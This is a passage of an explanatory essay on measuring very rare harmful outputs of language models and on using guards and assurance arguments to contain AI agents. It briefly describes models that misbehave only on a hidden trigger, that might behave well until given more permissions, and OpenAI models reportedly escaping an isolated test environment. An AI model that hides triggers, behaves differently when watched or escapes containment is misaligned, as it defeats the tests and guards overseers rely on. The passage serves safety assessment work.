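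### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Plain sampling takes a great deal of computation even for probabilities much larger than 10^-9. *SCARCE* reports that estimating a probability of 10^-5 to within about 10 per cent takes 10 million runs of the model. The same precision for 10^-9 would take 100 billion. Researchers have looked for methods that need far fewer runs.

An early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tested estimation methods on three tiny models with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model given random text would pick a particular token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random text and chose tokens for which this probability was between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they established with 4.3 billion samples. They gave each method the equivalent of only 65,536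 samples.

The most successful approach was importance sampling. The researchers draw inputs from a changed distribution in which the rare output is common, then give each success a weight:

weight = probability under the original distribution ÷ probability under the changed one

If the changed distribution produces the output one time in ten, and each success has a weight of 10^-8, the estimate is 10^-9. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a curve to the model's internal activity and extrapolating to the rare output. This worked less well than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. They remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the failure. If a model behaved badly only when its input contained a code that nobody could guess, the search would find nothing and the estimate would be zero.

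*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searches over inputs often find no trigger for the rarest outputs, while extrapolation from a model's internal activity tends to overestimate their probability. It proposes splitting the problem into levels, each closer to the rare output than the last. If one input in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, nine levels give a probability of 10^-9, and engineers can measure each step with a modest sample. However, they need a way to score how close each input came, and it is not obvious how to define closeness to a catastrophe.

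Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the most dangerous queries in a large deployment from a small test. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer, which can be positive even if it refuses on the first try. They converted the probabilities into scores and fitted a straight line through the ten highest:

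highest expected score among n queries = c + d × log n

The line, with constants c and d taken from a test of 900 queries, can be used to predict the worst query among 90,000. At that size, 86 per cent of the forecasts about dangerous chemicals and biological agents were within a factor of ten, compared with 72 per cent across all the sizes tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

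Jones and colleagues' deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests, and the queries for both came from the same source. They expect the line to extend much further. Going from 1,000 queries to 10^12 would mean extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude, similar to Butler and Finelli's extrapolation of software failures across eleven.

The line can also miss a rare kind of query altogether. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that a test of m queries contains none of a rare kind while a deployment of N queries contains at least one. If a fraction ε of all queries are of that kind:

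probability ≈ e^(-mε) × (1 - e^(-Nε))

If one query in 10 million is of the dangerous kind, a test of 100,000 queries has about a 99 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment of a billion queries would be expected to contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten worst queries provide no information about the dangerous kind.

By September 2026, researchers could check estimates down to 10^-9 on larger, though still small, models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random sampling produces a given output. They adjust the model's weights until the output becomes common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to recover the original probability. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion weights. For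 one group of events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used to alter the model.

With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. The FAA tolerates a factor of three. The method can also underestimate badly if the altered model keeps producing one version of the failure and rarely the others. It also doesn't estimate how often users will send the prompt.

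Some methods now work on frontier models without access to their weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, and covers ten open-weight and two frontier models. A computer can measure resource use directly, but for deception or sabotage, someone first has to define the event and build a reliable detector. These methods could supply numbers for some entries on a list of failure conditions, but they cannot complete the list.

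### Guards and assurance

Aviation also relies on design rules, which may be easier to transfer to AI than its probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the principle that engineers need a near-complete understanding of any component on which safety depends. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they want designers to trust the AI as little as possible. They propose that simpler systems, some of them conventional software with strong assurance, guard the AI and block dangerous actions. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the aim as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

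Under the fail-safe rule, designers of AI agents would assume that the model will misbehave on any given run, and arrange the surrounding system so that misbehaviour alone cannot cause a catastrophe. The cybersecurity tests would not have met this standard. The models ran without their usual safeguards, so one misconfigured network was enough to expose outside companies. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A second barrier, set up and checked separately, would have been useful however likely the models were to misbehave.

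Guards also reduce the confidence that assessors need in the model itself. Suppose they are 99 per cent sure that it lacks a catastrophic flaw. To meet the illustrative limit of 5 × 10^-7 per year, the guards must then fail to contain the flaw with a probability of no more than:

5 × 10^-7 ÷ 0.01 = 5 × 10^-5

That is twice as strict as the 1 in 10,000 that draft British nuclear guidance allowed engineers to assume for safety-critical software. Two independent guards could together reach 1 in 20,000 if each failed about 7 times in 1,000. These numbers are ambitious, but much closer to what engineers can assess than 5 × 10^-19.

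The calculation assumes that a guard can recognise danger and that the model cannot defeat it. A conventional program can stop an agent from opening a network connection or spending more than a set amount, but it cannot judge whether a chemistry answer would help a poisoner. A guard that can do so probably needs machine learning itself. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem for guards that have to perceive their surroundings, and suggest using diverse components and several layers. A capable model can also get past network barriers, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of an isolated test environment shortly before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents.

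An alternative is to make the AI itself trustworthy, for example with the mathematical guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Bloomfield and Rushby call that programme speculative, and they are right about systems that exist today. But their own approach also has a drawback, because tighter guards limit what an agent can do, and developers are selling agents for their ability to act without someone approving each step.

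Bootstrapping, in which early use of a small fleet justifies a larger one, might also work for AI. Developers could release a model to a few users, or with few permissions, and then expand gradually. But bootstrapping also requires the system to stay the same as its use grows, and OpenAI released several GPT-5-series models within months to an already very large user base. A model might also behave well only until it gets more permissions, which would make its early record misleading.

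Finding a substitute for development assurance levels is harder. Level A software has 71 fixed objectives, and a certifier can check whether the developer has met each one. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby consider how the engineering of critical systems could support AI companies' safety frameworks. Some companies now publish written arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, and outsiders can criticise these arguments even if they cannot calculate a failure rate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a "very low" catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the section on this risk with access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.
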